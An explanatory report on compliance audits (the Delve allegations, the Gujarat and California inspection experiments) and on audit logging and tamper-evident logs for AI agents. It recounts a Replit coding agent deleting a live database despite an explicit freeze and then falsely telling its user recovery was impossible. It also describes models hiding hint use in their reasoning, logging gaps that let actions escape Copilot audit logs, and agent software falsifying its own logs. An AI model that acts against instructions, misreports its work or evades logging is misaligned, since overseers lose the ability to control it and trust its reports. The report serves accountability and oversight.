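Delve denied the allegations. Its founder offered all customers free retesting and re-audits, according to Digital Today. In early April the company said its document templates were only starting points and that it was removing substandard audit firms from its network. Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to Observatorio Global. By dropping audit firms for poor work, Delve conceded that some of the auditing was inadequate, but not that it had invented evidence.

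Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory and the two parted ways in early April. Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026) quotes a leaked message in which Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, reportedly told other founders that it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. At the time, Delve was also accused of taking another Y Combinator company's software and selling it as its own, so the expulsion cannot be treated as a finding about the audit reports.

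In a notice on its ethics page, the AICPA said it was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor. It promised to act against members if it found that auditors had ignored professional standards, skipped peer review or worked without a license, and said it could refer cases to state boards of accountancy. This kind of discipline may have less effect on a software company that is not an accounting firm, because it has no audit license to lose.

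The main court case is a proposed class action in Texas. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on April 5, 2026 against Delve, Mercor and the developer of the AI software LiteLLM. They allege that Delve had fabricated certifications since about 2023. Filing a complaint requires far less evidence than winning the case. None of the lawsuit's filing, the AICPA's notice or Y Combinator's decision established whether Delve had faked the reports.

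### What the LiteLLM attack does and does not show

LiteLLM is open-source software that lets an application use many AI models through a single interface. *SOC 2 Won't Save You From Supply Chain Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) reports that on March 24, 2026, two LiteLLM releases containing malware that steals login credentials appeared on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. ComplianceHub.Wiki dates the attack to March 27, which cannot be right if reporters were already covering it on March 25. The releases stayed up for between about 40 minutes and three hours, depending on the account.

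LiteLLM held SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certifications, both obtained through Delve, when it was attacked. TechCrunch's *Delve did the security compliance on LiteLLM, an AI project* (2026) reports that LiteLLM's website still displayed both on March 25. TechInformed reports that LiteLLM listed a SOC 2 Type II report, the more demanding type.

No link between the certifications and the attack appears to have emerged. The attackers used LiteLLM's credentials for publishing its software. To blame the certifications, someone would have to show that LiteLLM's audit was deficient, that an honest audit would have covered and found the weakness that exposed those credentials, and that LiteLLM would then have fixed it in time. An honest audit could easily have missed the weakness, because SOC 2 auditors test the commitments and systems that the client puts in scope.

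One victim among Delve's customers is also weak evidence about the rest. If Delve had 1,000 customers and 2% of all companies suffered a breach each year, about 20 of its customers would suffer one each year even if Delve's work were excellent. LiteLLM attracted attention because it was attacked days after the accusations appeared.

The damage spread beyond the company that held the certificates. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reported that Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, had confirmed a major data breach after the attack on LiteLLM. Mercor was not a Delve customer, but the Texas plaintiffs argue that LiteLLM used its certifications to assure companies like Mercor that its security was sound. How much harm a better audit report could have prevented depends partly on whether anyone at Mercor read the report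 before installing the software.

Companies that rely on a flawed certificate may also face legal liability, as IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns. That could give buyers, such as a shop that would have to compensate customers for the refund agent's mistakes, more reason to read the full report and check who the auditor was, when the audit took place and what it tested.

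LiteLLM left Delve within a week. Dholakia announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that the company would seek new certifications with Vanta, a Delve competitor, and find independent auditors itself. LiteLLM later announced a new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*. Choosing its own auditor keeps the compliance vendor from influencing the selection, but LiteLLM is still a client of the firm that audits it.

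### Auditors whom the client did not choose

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when the client loses control of the audit. Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and each plant picked and paid its own auditor, much as the refund company does. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to change these rules for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

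Under the new rules, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at some plants (a "back-check"). In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy, as measured by the back-checks. The other plants kept the old system, and the researchers had pollution measured independently at those plants too.

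Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, such as soot and dust, when about 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, where an auditor would put a number to pass the plant without attracting attention.

Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. If plants' pollution levels followed a bell curve, that would move an average plant to about the 42nd percentile. The cuts came mainly from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator once it received accurate readings.

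This is unusually good evidence because random assignment rules out the selection effects that complicate the insurance figures, and because the researchers measured pollution directly instead of relying on the auditors. One large limitation is that random assignment, central payment and back-checks all began together, and the accuracy bonuses were added in the second year, so the experiment cannot cleanly separate their effects.

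Inspections alone may achieve much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports a separate Gujarat experiment in which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly selected plants, and compliance rose only slightly. The regulator mostly reserved heavy penalties for extreme polluters, and the extra random visits rarely found new ones. Plants that expect no punishment for moderate violations have little reason to fix them, even when they are inspected more often.

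### Random inspections in California

California's workplace inspections more clearly reduced harm. The state's safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in high-hazard industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen.

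Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Together, these estimates imply that the average cost per injury fell by about 18%, perhaps because inspections prevented some of the worst accidents. The researchers found no detectable loss of jobs or sales.

Workplaces in both groups knew an inspector might come, so the comparison measures the effect of an actual visit but not any benefit from the threat of one. The full effect of an inspection program could therefore be larger than 9.4%.

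A Californian inspector differs from a SOC 2 auditor in nearly every relevant way. The state picks the workplace, pays the inspector, and can order repairs and impose fines. The inspector looks at machinery and working conditions as well as documents, and the employer gets no certificate to show to customers. The study is therefore good evidence for independent inspection with penalties, but very indirect evidence for any audit or certificate that a company buys.

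### Better financial audits and fewer breaches

The evidence closest to data security comes from the annual audits of American listed companies. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2025) examined whether better audits of the accounts also protect other data. Auditors have to test the computer systems behind the financial figures, and companies often keep customer records on the same systems.

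Because careful companies may hire better auditors, Liu looked for events that improved an auditor without the client asking for it. One was inspection by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that checks the auditors of listed companies. The other was a breach at one of the auditor's clients, which could teach the auditor what to look for at its other clients. Auditors went through these events in different years, so she could compare their clients with the clients of auditors that had not yet been through one.

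The effect sizes below come from the working paper, Liu (2023). In the published article, Liu used inspections that found weaknesses in how auditors had tested clients' IT systems, and again found significantly fewer breaches.

| Event that improved the auditor | Fall in clients' yearly breach risk | Relative reduction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| First PCAOB inspection | 0.4 percentage points | About 20% | Significant only at the 10% level, and the fall began a year early |
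| Breach at another client | 0.7 percentage points | About 40% | Not significant after allowing for each state's yearly conditions |

Liu measured the second effect only among clients in different states from the breached company, to rule out their having heard the news from a neighbor. The learning took at least two years to reduce breaches. When she also controlled for year-to-year changes in each state, the estimate more than doubled but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

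Breach risk may have fallen before the first inspections because companies expected a tougher audit and improved their controls. It may also have been falling already for some other reason, in which case the test overstates the inspections' effect. The inspections in this test also mainly concerned small audit firms, which may have had more to learn than the largest ones.

From interviews with 36 auditors, lawyers, regulators and others, Liu proposes two ways in which an audit of the accounts could prevent a breach:

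1. Auditors pass on information. An auditor who finds that too many employees can alter payroll records may alert the company to the same weakness in its customer database.
2. Companies prepare for scrutiny. If managers know that an auditor will test access rights, they have a reason to fix them first, and they rarely fix them in the financial systems alone.

The reductions were generally larger in companies with more integrated computer systems, as the first explanation predicts, but those differences were not statistically significant. The interviews are useful for generating explanations, but auditors are not neutral about the value of auditing. *Fortifying the nonbreached* (2025) provides independent support for the learning effect, finding that auditors with a breached client became more vigilant about cybersecurity at their other clients.

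Oversight has not made these audits reliable. Inspections from 2019 to 2024 kept finding that both large and small audit firms failed to test automated controls and data from IT systems, according to the American Accounting Association's *Does “Catching Up” on Technology Affect the Effectiveness of Increased Regulation*. But the PCAOB's 2025 inspections found significantly fewer audits with insufficient evidence than in 2024, the Journal of Accountancy reported.

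### What separates the successes from the failures

The schemes differ in who controls the assessor and what follows from a bad result:

| Scheme | Who picks the assessor? | Who pays? | Does anyone recheck the work? | What can follow from a bad result? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | Website | Website | Mostly only after complaints | Loss of the seal, which was very rare | Certified sites were worse than others |
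| Gujarat, old rules | Plant | Plant | Rarely | Penalties, if the regulator learned the truth | Most violations went unreported |
| Gujarat, new rules | Random assignment | Central fund | Random back-checks | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors, penalties for plants | 80% fewer false passes, less pollution |
| California inspections | State | State | The state supervises its own inspectors | Fines and orders to fix hazards | 9.4% fewer injuries |
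| Audits of listed companies | Company | Company | PCAOB inspections | Penalties for auditors, public disclosure by companies | Probably fewer breaches |

Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors, so if Liu is right, outside rechecking can reduce harm even when that conflict of interest remains. Rechecking is also easier to add to SOC 2 than a central fund. If the Delve allegations are true, it was the most obvious missing safeguard, and a second auditor could have discovered the problem in an afternoon by asking a few clients about their board meetings.

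Consequences seem as necessary as accurate audits. Accurate readings led Gujarat's worst polluters to clean up because a regulator could punish them, whereas extra inspections that found only moderate violations changed little. A SOC 2 report carries no fine, so most of the pressure has to come from customers willing to leave. If the shops sign with the refund company regardless of what the report contains, even an honest auditor will have trouble getting the $200 limit fixed.

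A large customer could borrow much of the Gujarat design without waiting for a new law. It could pick the auditor at random from a list it trusts, have the supplier pay the fee into an account the supplier does not control, and recheck some of the auditor's work. The refund limit would be easy to recheck, since a second tester can attempt another $201 refund. Rechecking the agent's judgments would take more work, because someone would have to reopen individual refunds and find out whether the parcels had really gone missing.

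## What an agent's audit log records and what it misses

To reopen a refund, an investigator needs to know what the shopper wrote, what the agent looked up and who approved the payment. No single system handles all three, so the company has to decide in advance what to record and where.

### One refund from message to payment

Suppose that on November 3 a shopper writes that a $240 order never arrived. The company could record something useful at each step:

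| Step | What to record | System that can record it |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper sends a message | The text, the time and how the shopper logged in | Chat system |
| The company's software adds its standing instructions and passes everything to the model | Versions of the model and the prompt | Software that runs the agent |
| The agent looks up the order and the carrier's tracking page | Which records it read and what they contained at that moment | Order database, tracking tool |
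| The model proposes a refund | The full output, with any written reasoning | Software that runs the agent |
| The agent calls the refund function | The function, order and amount, and the account and permission it used | Payment software |
| A supervisor approves | Who approved, when, and what was on the screen | Approval system |
| The payment goes out | The amount, the result and a payment reference | Payment software |

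The contents of the tracking page matter because the carrier may correct them later. If the log holds only a link, an investigator in December may read "lost" where the agent read "delivered". What the supervisor's screen displayed also matters, because a supervisor who saw only the agent's summary never checked the facts behind it. If the log records the model and prompt versions, the company can trace a run of bad refunds to a particular update.

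A log entry for the payment might look like this:

```
time             2026-11-03 14:02:41
trace number     7f3a91
agent            refund-agent (its own account)
acting for       shopper 20418
instruction      message 88213
data read        order 5512; carrier status "delivered Oct 31"
model output     output 88214
tool call        issue_refund, order 5512, $240.00
permission used  refunds on this shopper's orders
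authorized by    M. Ortiz (asked 14:02:37, approved 14:02:39)
result           paid, reference 90177
versions         model 4.2, prompt 31
```

Every system attaches the trace number to its records of this refund so that someone can collect them later. The message and output numbers point to text that the company keeps in a separate store with tighter access.

According to this entry, Ortiz took two seconds to approve a refund for a parcel that the carrier had marked as delivered. If the log had recorded only the time, the account, the amount and Ortiz's name, the refund would have looked normal.

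### What other systems record and what the agent reports

Most of these details are infrastructure records, which come from the payment software, the database and the approval system rather than from the model. If the agent writes "I checked with the carrier and refunded you $240", a log of that message can prove that the model produced it, but not that the agent contacted the carrier. To confirm the contact, an investigator needs the record of the lookup.

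In July 2025, a coding agent's statements badly misled the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who was using it to build an app on Replit, a software development platform. According to his company, SaaStr, he had declared a freeze and told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to change anything. The agent still deleted the live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. It then told him that recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

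Lemkin wrote in a post, reproduced by LatestLY, that the platform's rollback function worked when he tried it. According to a description of the function quoted by The Stack, a rollback also covers database changes.

There is evidence of the deletion besides the agent's own account. Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database*, quoted a post in which Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and called this unacceptable.

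The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries came back empty, and SaaStr repeats this as part of the explanation. This statement is no more reliable than the claim about recovery, since a model can generate a plausible confession as easily as a false denial. SaaStr calls the false claim a lie, but also mentions that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the agent may have made up an answer it could not look up.

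Infrastructure records could have settled both matters. The database server could have logged the delete command, the account that sent it and the time. A list of stored backups would have shown whether recovery was possible. Lemkin told Nolan that he would now challenge such a statement from the agent.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a company can store that reasoning in the log. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that it is a clue to why the model acted, not proof. In a typical experiment, researchers add a hint to a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. Models often switch to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning, though the rate varies widely between models and tasks.

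The model's written reasoning is still worth keeping. It tends to be more informative when the task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its steps, and researchers who read it have caught models planning to cheat. But training that penalizes such passages can teach a model to omit them and keep cheating. Some providers also give customers only a summary of the reasoning, which makes the log a less direct record of what produced the output.

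A company can test an explanation by replaying the case. Suppose the shopper also threatened to post a bad review, but the agent's reasoning mentions only the missing parcel. The company could run the case 20 times with the threat and 20 times without it. If the agent pays 18 times with the threat and 5 times without it, the threat probably influenced the decision. A faithful replay requires the original message, retrieved data and prompt, as well as access to the same version of the model.

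### Whose action it was

Agents often use a person's login. If an employee connects the refund agent to the payment software through her own account, the payment log will list every refund under her name, including those the agent issued. An investigator might guess from the time and speed of the refunds which ones were the agent's, but a guess is a poor basis for discipline or a lawsuit. The specimen entry avoids this problem because the agent has its own account and the log separately records the person the agent acts for.

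Responsibility is harder to trace when several agents share the work. Suppose the refund agent queries the carrier's agent about whether a parcel arrived, and that agent forwards the query to a third. The refund company's log may contain only the reply "lost". If the third agent looked up the wrong parcel, the evidence is in another company's log. A shared trace number would let the companies match their records, but if one system drops the number, they can't use it to trace any refund past that system.

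The "authorized by" field can also mislead in such a chain. Ortiz approved only one payment. If the third agent also emails the shopper's address to a courier, a log that copies Ortiz's name onto every later action would list Ortiz as authorizing an email that nobody approved.

### Tools without records, and records without text

Some tools keep no log. An old program that issues store credit might just reply "OK". The agent's log can record the call and the reply, but nobody can check the tool's own records to see whether the credit was issued or how much it was. Tools that run other programs are even harder to audit. If the log shows that the agent ran a script called "cleanup" but nobody kept the script, a reviewer can't tell from that entry whether it deleted a few temporary files or thousands of order histories.

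Companies also leave text out of logs deliberately, because someone could steal the private data in a full record of shoppers' messages. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, omits chat titles and text from the audit logs that its business customers can export. The export covers 180 days and gives only identifiers, but an account's primary owner can export the text separately.

Anthropic's *Compliance API 常见问题* (FAQ) describes a longer record: an activity feed kept for six years. The feed also omits prompts and responses, and it starts only when the customer turns it on. How long the chat text is kept depends on the customer's retention rules, and users can delete it sooner. An investigator could therefore find that a chat took place three years ago but have no way to learn what it said.

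Default settings can also leave text out of the log. According to CodeNote's *How to Get Audit Logs on Claude Team Plan*, the usage data that Claude's software can send to a customer's monitoring system includes the length of each prompt, but it includes the full text only if the customer asks for it. If a shopper claimed that a parcel was lost, knowing the length of the message would not help a reviewer judge the claim.

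Cost is a weaker reason for dropping text from the log, at least for an agent like this one. Storing 200 kilobytes for each of the million accounts the agent opens in a year would take 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Logging costs more when an agent works with images or long documents, or when a logging service charges by volume.

### What the Model Context Protocol specifies

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI systems to tools such as an order database or a refund function. When its maintainers announced the latest release, dated July 28, 2026, they counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol (2026)). If MCP required good records, a large share of agents would have them.

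The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes the messages that a log would need to capture. Under its *Tools* specification (2026), a tool call contains an identifier, the tool's name and its arguments, and the reply contains the result and can flag an error. But MCP does not require the agent's software or the tool to keep a copy of these messages. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe credits an MCP release with giving companies central control over which agents may reach which systems, but criticizes the protocol for lacking built-in standards for tracing and logging.

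The criticism is fair on logging. MCP's July release deprecated a feature that let tools send log messages to the agent's software. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026) gives July 28, 2027 as the earliest date for a release without it. Until then, a tool may send log messages only for requests that enable them. The maintainers recommend writing to a local error stream or using OpenTelemetry, a separate open standard for collecting records from running software. According to the guide to MCP's Python kit, "Nothing in-protocol replaces" the old feature (Model Context Protocol). The loss is limited because the feature carried only the messages a tool's developer chose to send and was never a complete account of what the tool did.

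Duraphe's criticism about tracing is a little too strong, because the release documents how to attach optional OpenTelemetry trace numbers to a request. These numbers matter more than before because the same release removed sessions, which used to group a series of requests (Model Context Protocol (2026)). A tool must now treat each request independently. Unless the agent's software sends a trace number or the tool issues its own reference number, the tool's log may not show which calls belong to the same refund.

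Other details of the protocol affect what a log can prove:

- The agent's software should give its name with each request, but the name is optional and nobody verifies it. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns developers not to rely on it for security decisions. An entry that reads "refund-agent" is only as good as the login behind it.
- Requests sent over the web must now carry the tool's name in a header, the part of a message that intermediaries read first. A gateway, which is a program that all calls pass through, can therefore log every use of the refund function without opening the messages. A log made from those headers alone would normally omit the amount.
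- If the connection breaks before a reply arrives, the agent's software has to send the request again under a new identifier. The agent's log might then contain one failed refund and one successful refund while the payment software paid twice. Only the payment records can settle how much the shopper received.
- A person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call, but MCP does not make this mandatory. A tool can ask for confirmation, and the agent's software then repeats the call with the answer attached. The tool can log that answer, but the message does not prove that a person gave it.

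Agent identity is also unfinished in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In a roadmap published after the July release, its maintainers wrote that authorization is still built around a person approving access in a browser. They want a standard way to recognize agents that act for an absent user or delegate part of their authority to other agents. In an earlier roadmap, from March 2026, they listed audit trails among the problems companies have with MCP and expected most such work to take the form of optional extensions (Model Context Protocol). The later roadmap's five priorities include agent identity but not audit trails.

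### Gaps in Microsoft's logs

A vendor's audit log may be incomplete. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read and summarize a company's files, and Microsoft's audit log is supposed to record each time it does so. In July 2025 an employee of the security-training company Pistachio found that the log did not record the access if he asked Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it (Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*). A departing employee could have read confidential files this way without leaving a trace in that log.

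The flaw suggests that the log entry depended on how Copilot presented its answer, when it should have depended only on Copilot opening the file. The person being monitored could therefore prevent the entry by wording a request the right way. An entry made by the file storage system itself would not have had this weakness.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Pistachio that a full fix would arrive on August 17, 2025. It declined to issue a public vulnerability number because customers did not have to install anything, and said it had no plans to tell them about the flaw. According to Pistachio, another researcher had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. Pistachio concludes that the log of any organization that used Copilot before the fix is probably wrong, which may be too strong, because nobody has published how often Copilot left out the link in ordinary use. But the fix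 cannot restore entries that the software never wrote, so a missing entry from before August 18, 2025 does not prove that nobody read a file.

When a user reads a file through Copilot, Microsoft logs a Copilot interaction rather than an ordinary file access by the user. Pistachio considers this correct, and it does keep the user's own actions separate from the assistant's. But someone who searches only for ordinary file accesses will miss everything the user read through Copilot.

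A second, longer-lasting gap affected Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building custom agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that in August 2025 the tool failed to log four kinds of administrative change, including removing an agent's login requirement and turning off the recording of its conversations. Someone with editing rights could have made both changes, published the agent and then extracted its data as an anonymous visitor, and neither the changes nor the conversation would have appeared in the logs.

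Microsoft fixed all four by October. When Datadog repeated the test in November, the two changes just described were missing from the log again, and in March 2026 Microsoft was still logging them inconsistently. Microsoft's engineers said they could not reproduce the problem. Datadog sells monitoring software, but any customer can repeat its test by making a known change, waiting a day, and looking for the entry. An auditor who only read existing entries would not find a gap like this, and a single test in October would have missed its return.

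### Claude Cowork's missing sessions

For a time, Anthropic's audit records did not include any activity from Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. MintMCP, which recommends gateways as a remedy, reports that Anthropic said its audit logs, data exports and Compliance API (the interface customers' security software uses to collect records) all omitted Cowork. MintMCP also quotes Anthropic's advice: "Do not use Cowork for regulated workloads". An independent guide, Claude for Operators' *Audit & Compliance*, still listed the gap on February 13, 2026.

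Anthropic has since closed at least part of this gap. *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that Enterprise customers can retrieve Cowork sessions, and described the change as closing a gap. A session record includes the prompts, responses, tool call content, a verified user ID and timestamps. Anthropic launched this as a beta, and one copy of its help pages has the beta label while another does not. The company's current documentation lists Cowork among the products that the API covers, along with others such as Claude in Chrome (Anthropic).

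The announcement concerns only the Compliance API, so a customer that relies on the ordinary audit log export should run a test session and check whether it appears there. Older audit reports may also omit Cowork activity. In early 2026, a company whose staff used Cowork every day could have handed over a complete and genuine export of its Claude audit log that contained no record of that use.

### Whether the action was permitted or harmful

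A complete log establishes what happened but not whether it was allowed, because an agent can have access rights to do something its user has told it not to do. The Replit agent had direct access to the live database, so a "permission used" field would have recorded valid access when it deleted the data. Lemkin's prohibition existed only as text in a conversation, so an automated check that compared each action with the agent's access rights would not have flagged the deletion.

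Replit's agent now works on a separate development database and, for most apps, reads live data through a read-only copy. An attempt to delete live records through that copy should therefore fail, and a log could record the refusal.

Whether a refund causes harm is also a separate question from whether it follows the rules. An agent that splits a $380 refund into two payments of $190 breaks the company's rule, but if the parcel really was lost, the shopper gets what the shop owed. A $150 refund to a fraudster can comply with every rule and still be a loss. The two refunds might produce almost identical log entries, apart from the amounts.

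Ortiz may or may not have made a mistake in approving the $240 refund on November 3. The carrier's status was "delivered", but a thief might have taken the parcel from the doorstep, or the driver might have left it at the wrong house. To find out, the company would need the refund policy that applied that day, the driver's delivery photo and perhaps a call to the shopper.

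## What an evidence export can and cannot prove

A shop or auditor who asks about the $240 refund that Ortiz approved will rarely get to search the refund company's logs. The company sends an evidence export instead, which it prepares in about seven steps:

| Step | Who usually controls it | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|
| Select a period | The company, often with the auditor | Anything just outside it, such as the holiday rush |
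| Filter the entries | The company's engineers | Actions the search did not match, such as store credit |
| Redact private data | Privacy or legal staff | The shopper's message, order details |
| Match entries to a standard's requirements | Compliance software or a consultant | Entries that fit no requirement |
| Summarize | Compliance software, sometimes using AI | Timing and exceptions |
| Sign | A manager or the company's software | Nothing new, but the signature also covers earlier mistakes |
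| Hand over | The company | Files it does not send, and the chance to search the rest |

The Ortiz refund could pass through all seven steps without anyone writing anything false. Privacy staff delete the order details, including the carrier's "delivered" status. The compliance software matches the entry to a rule that refunds above $200 need a supervisor's approval. According to the summary, all 1,500 large refunds in the quarter had that approval. This is true, but the reader can no longer see how hasty Ortiz's approval was.

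An auditor can limit these losses by running the search themselves, or by asking for the exact search terms and the number of entries the company removed at each step. Cryptography can protect other parts of the path.

### How a hash chain exposes a change

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes to its entries mathematically. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. The function must be easy to compute, but finding two different inputs with the same fingerprint must be infeasible. Haber and Stornetta used such functions in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991) to stop a time-stamping service from backdating documents. Each certificate the service issued contained information from the previous one, so nobody could insert a new certificate into the middle of the sequence.

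In a log, the same idea gives a hash chain:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ e(i))

Here e(i) is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. As a toy example, suppose the hash function multiplies the previous fingerprint by 37, adds the refund amount, and keeps the last three digits. The chain below starts from 1, and someone later changes the second refund from $180 to $80.

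| Entry | Original amount | Original fingerprint | Amount after the change | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $240 | 277 | $240 | 277 |
| 2 | $180 | 429 | $80 | 329 |
| 3 | $95 | 968 | $95 | 268 |

The third fingerprint changes even though the third entry does not, so an auditor who wrote down 968 when the log was new will notice the change. The toy function is too weak for real use, because a forger could also change the third refund to $795 and get 968 again. Cryptographers design real hash functions to make finding such a match infeasible.

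In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, Schneier and Kelsey describe a way to protect a log on a computer that an attacker might take over. The computer seals each entry with a secret key, computes the next key from it with a one-way function, and destroys the old key. An attacker who breaks in at noon finds only the current key and cannot forge the morning's entries. Schneier and Kelsey point out that nothing protects entries written after the break-in, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but cannot prevent one. The method is weaker against a company that plans to falsify its own log, since the company could keep copies of the old keys.

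### Merkle trees

To check one entry against the end of a hash chain, an auditor has to process every later entry, which is slow in a large log. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs and repeating this with the results until one fingerprint, the root, covers the whole log.

With four entries, an auditor who holds the root can check entry 1 using two other fingerprints. The auditor hashes entry 1, combines the result with the fingerprint of entry 2, combines that with the joint fingerprint of entries 3 and 4, and compares the answer with the root. Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so proving that a refund belongs to a log of a million entries takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

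Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* adapted the tree to logs that keep growing. For a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event is in the log, while their prototype needed 3 kilobytes. Their tree can also prove that today's log still contains everything last month's log did.

Proving that each entry is genuine does not show that the company chose the entries fairly. The company could pick 25 flattering refunds and prove that each one belongs to the log. Crosby and Wallach describe a way to prove that search results include every matching entry. For example, each branch of the tree could record the amount of the largest refund beneath it. An auditor who asks for all refunds above $200 could then confirm that every branch the company skipped has a maximum of $200 or less. This would protect the filtering step,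 but only for refunds in the log.

### Why an outsider must hold the latest fingerprint

In the three-entry example, a company that changes $180 to $80 can recompute the later fingerprints and hand over a consistent chain ending in 268. Only someone who already holds the original final fingerprint, 968, can show that the company rewrote the chain. The company therefore has to give its latest fingerprint to an outside party, which is called anchoring.

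A newspaper can serve this purpose. The company Surety has run a chain based on Haber and Stornetta's work since 1995. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) has photographs of Haber with the chain's current fingerprint in the *New York Times*. Surety would have to alter every printed copy to hide a change to the chain.

Someone also has to audit the log. Crosby and Wallach warn that a log keeper who knows nobody will audit an entry can alter it without being caught. A dishonest log keeper could also show different logs to different customers, so customers need to compare the fingerprints they receive.

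Recent proposals for AI agents mostly combine these older techniques. *NovaFabric* (2026) packages the record of a whole agent run and adds a signature, a trusted timestamp and a Merkle tree. *Right to History* (2026) records agents' actions in a log modeled on Certificate Transparency, the public logs of websites' security certificates. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) warns that customers still have to trust an operator that keeps the log entirely within its own systems.

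*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log that supports redaction. Each fingerprint covers a digest of an entry's contents, so the company can erase the contents and the chain still verifies. The system also logs the erasure, so an auditor can tell a redacted entry from a missing one.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) gives the most detailed cost figures, from a test of a system that writes the fingerprint of each batch of events to a public blockchain. The system added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and writing the fingerprints for 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost $2.30. If the refund agent produced one event for each of the million accounts it opens in a year, writing the fingerprints would cost about $23 and the added data would take up about half a gigabyte. A batch would fill every 53 minutes on average, so the company could still rewrite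 roughly the last hour of events without being detected.

A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues recommend one mainly when two parties have not agreed on a neutral third party to hold the fingerprints. They consider a hash chain in write-once storage sufficient for an internal audit.

### What a verified log leaves open

A successful check against an outside fingerprint proves that the recorded entries have not changed since the company committed to them. It does not prove that the company recorded everything, that the entries were true, or that the agent's actions were acceptable. Bindschaedler and colleagues call completeness an "explicit non-goal" of their system.

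Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a log can pass its integrity check even when its entries are false. They made the software that runs a coding agent falsify its own log in 28 runs, leaving out the model's reply in 14 and adding a sentence the model had never written in the other 14. The log's hash chain verified all 28 times because the software had computed the fingerprints from the false entries.

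A second log, kept by separate software outside the agent's control, exposed all 28. In a stricter test, with rules fixed in advance, comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations and produced no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The comparison also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had dropped tool calls from its record in 19 of 28 runs.

Such outside records are rare. Dai and colleagues had an AI model examine the source code of 16 agent frameworks, and it found none that keeps a record outsiders can check without trusting the framework. A model from a second vendor also found none.

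Zhao (2026) proves in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that better signatures cannot reveal actions missing from the log. Suppose the agent issues two approved refunds and logs both. Now suppose it also issues a third without approval, and its software leaves that one out of the log. The log, the signature and the outside fingerprint are identical in both cases, so no test of those three things alone can show an auditor that every refund was approved.

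Disproving the claim is easier. One confirmed refund with no matching approval is enough, provided that the approval records for that period are complete.

An approval entry is no more reliable than the agent's other statements if the agent's own software wrote it. Zhao gives more weight to a separate authorization system that records a person's approval of the exact action before it happens. For a refund, the approval would specify the order and the amount.

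### Comparing the export with someone else's count

Auditors test completeness by reconciliation, which means comparing two parties' records of the same events. Suppose the refund company's quarterly export lists 9,940 refunds, but the payment provider counted 10,000. The company has to explain the other 60. It might find that 25 fell into a different quarter because the provider uses another time zone, and that employees issued 27 by hand through the agent's account, which leaves eight unexplained.

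The agent may have issued those eight through a route that nobody logged, or its software may have dropped the entries. An employee may also have used the agent's account. The same problem arises in Zhao's worked example, where a signed log passes verification and contains three emails, but the mail gateway shows four. The auditor can't tell who sent the fourth because the account is shared.

Even if the totals were equal, the log could omit 60 real refunds and include 60 that never happened. The company has to check each refund in the log against the provider's list, and each refund on the list against the log, by payment reference and amount. A random sample of 25 refunds from the provider's list has only a 14% chance of including any of the missing 60, while a full match finds all of them.

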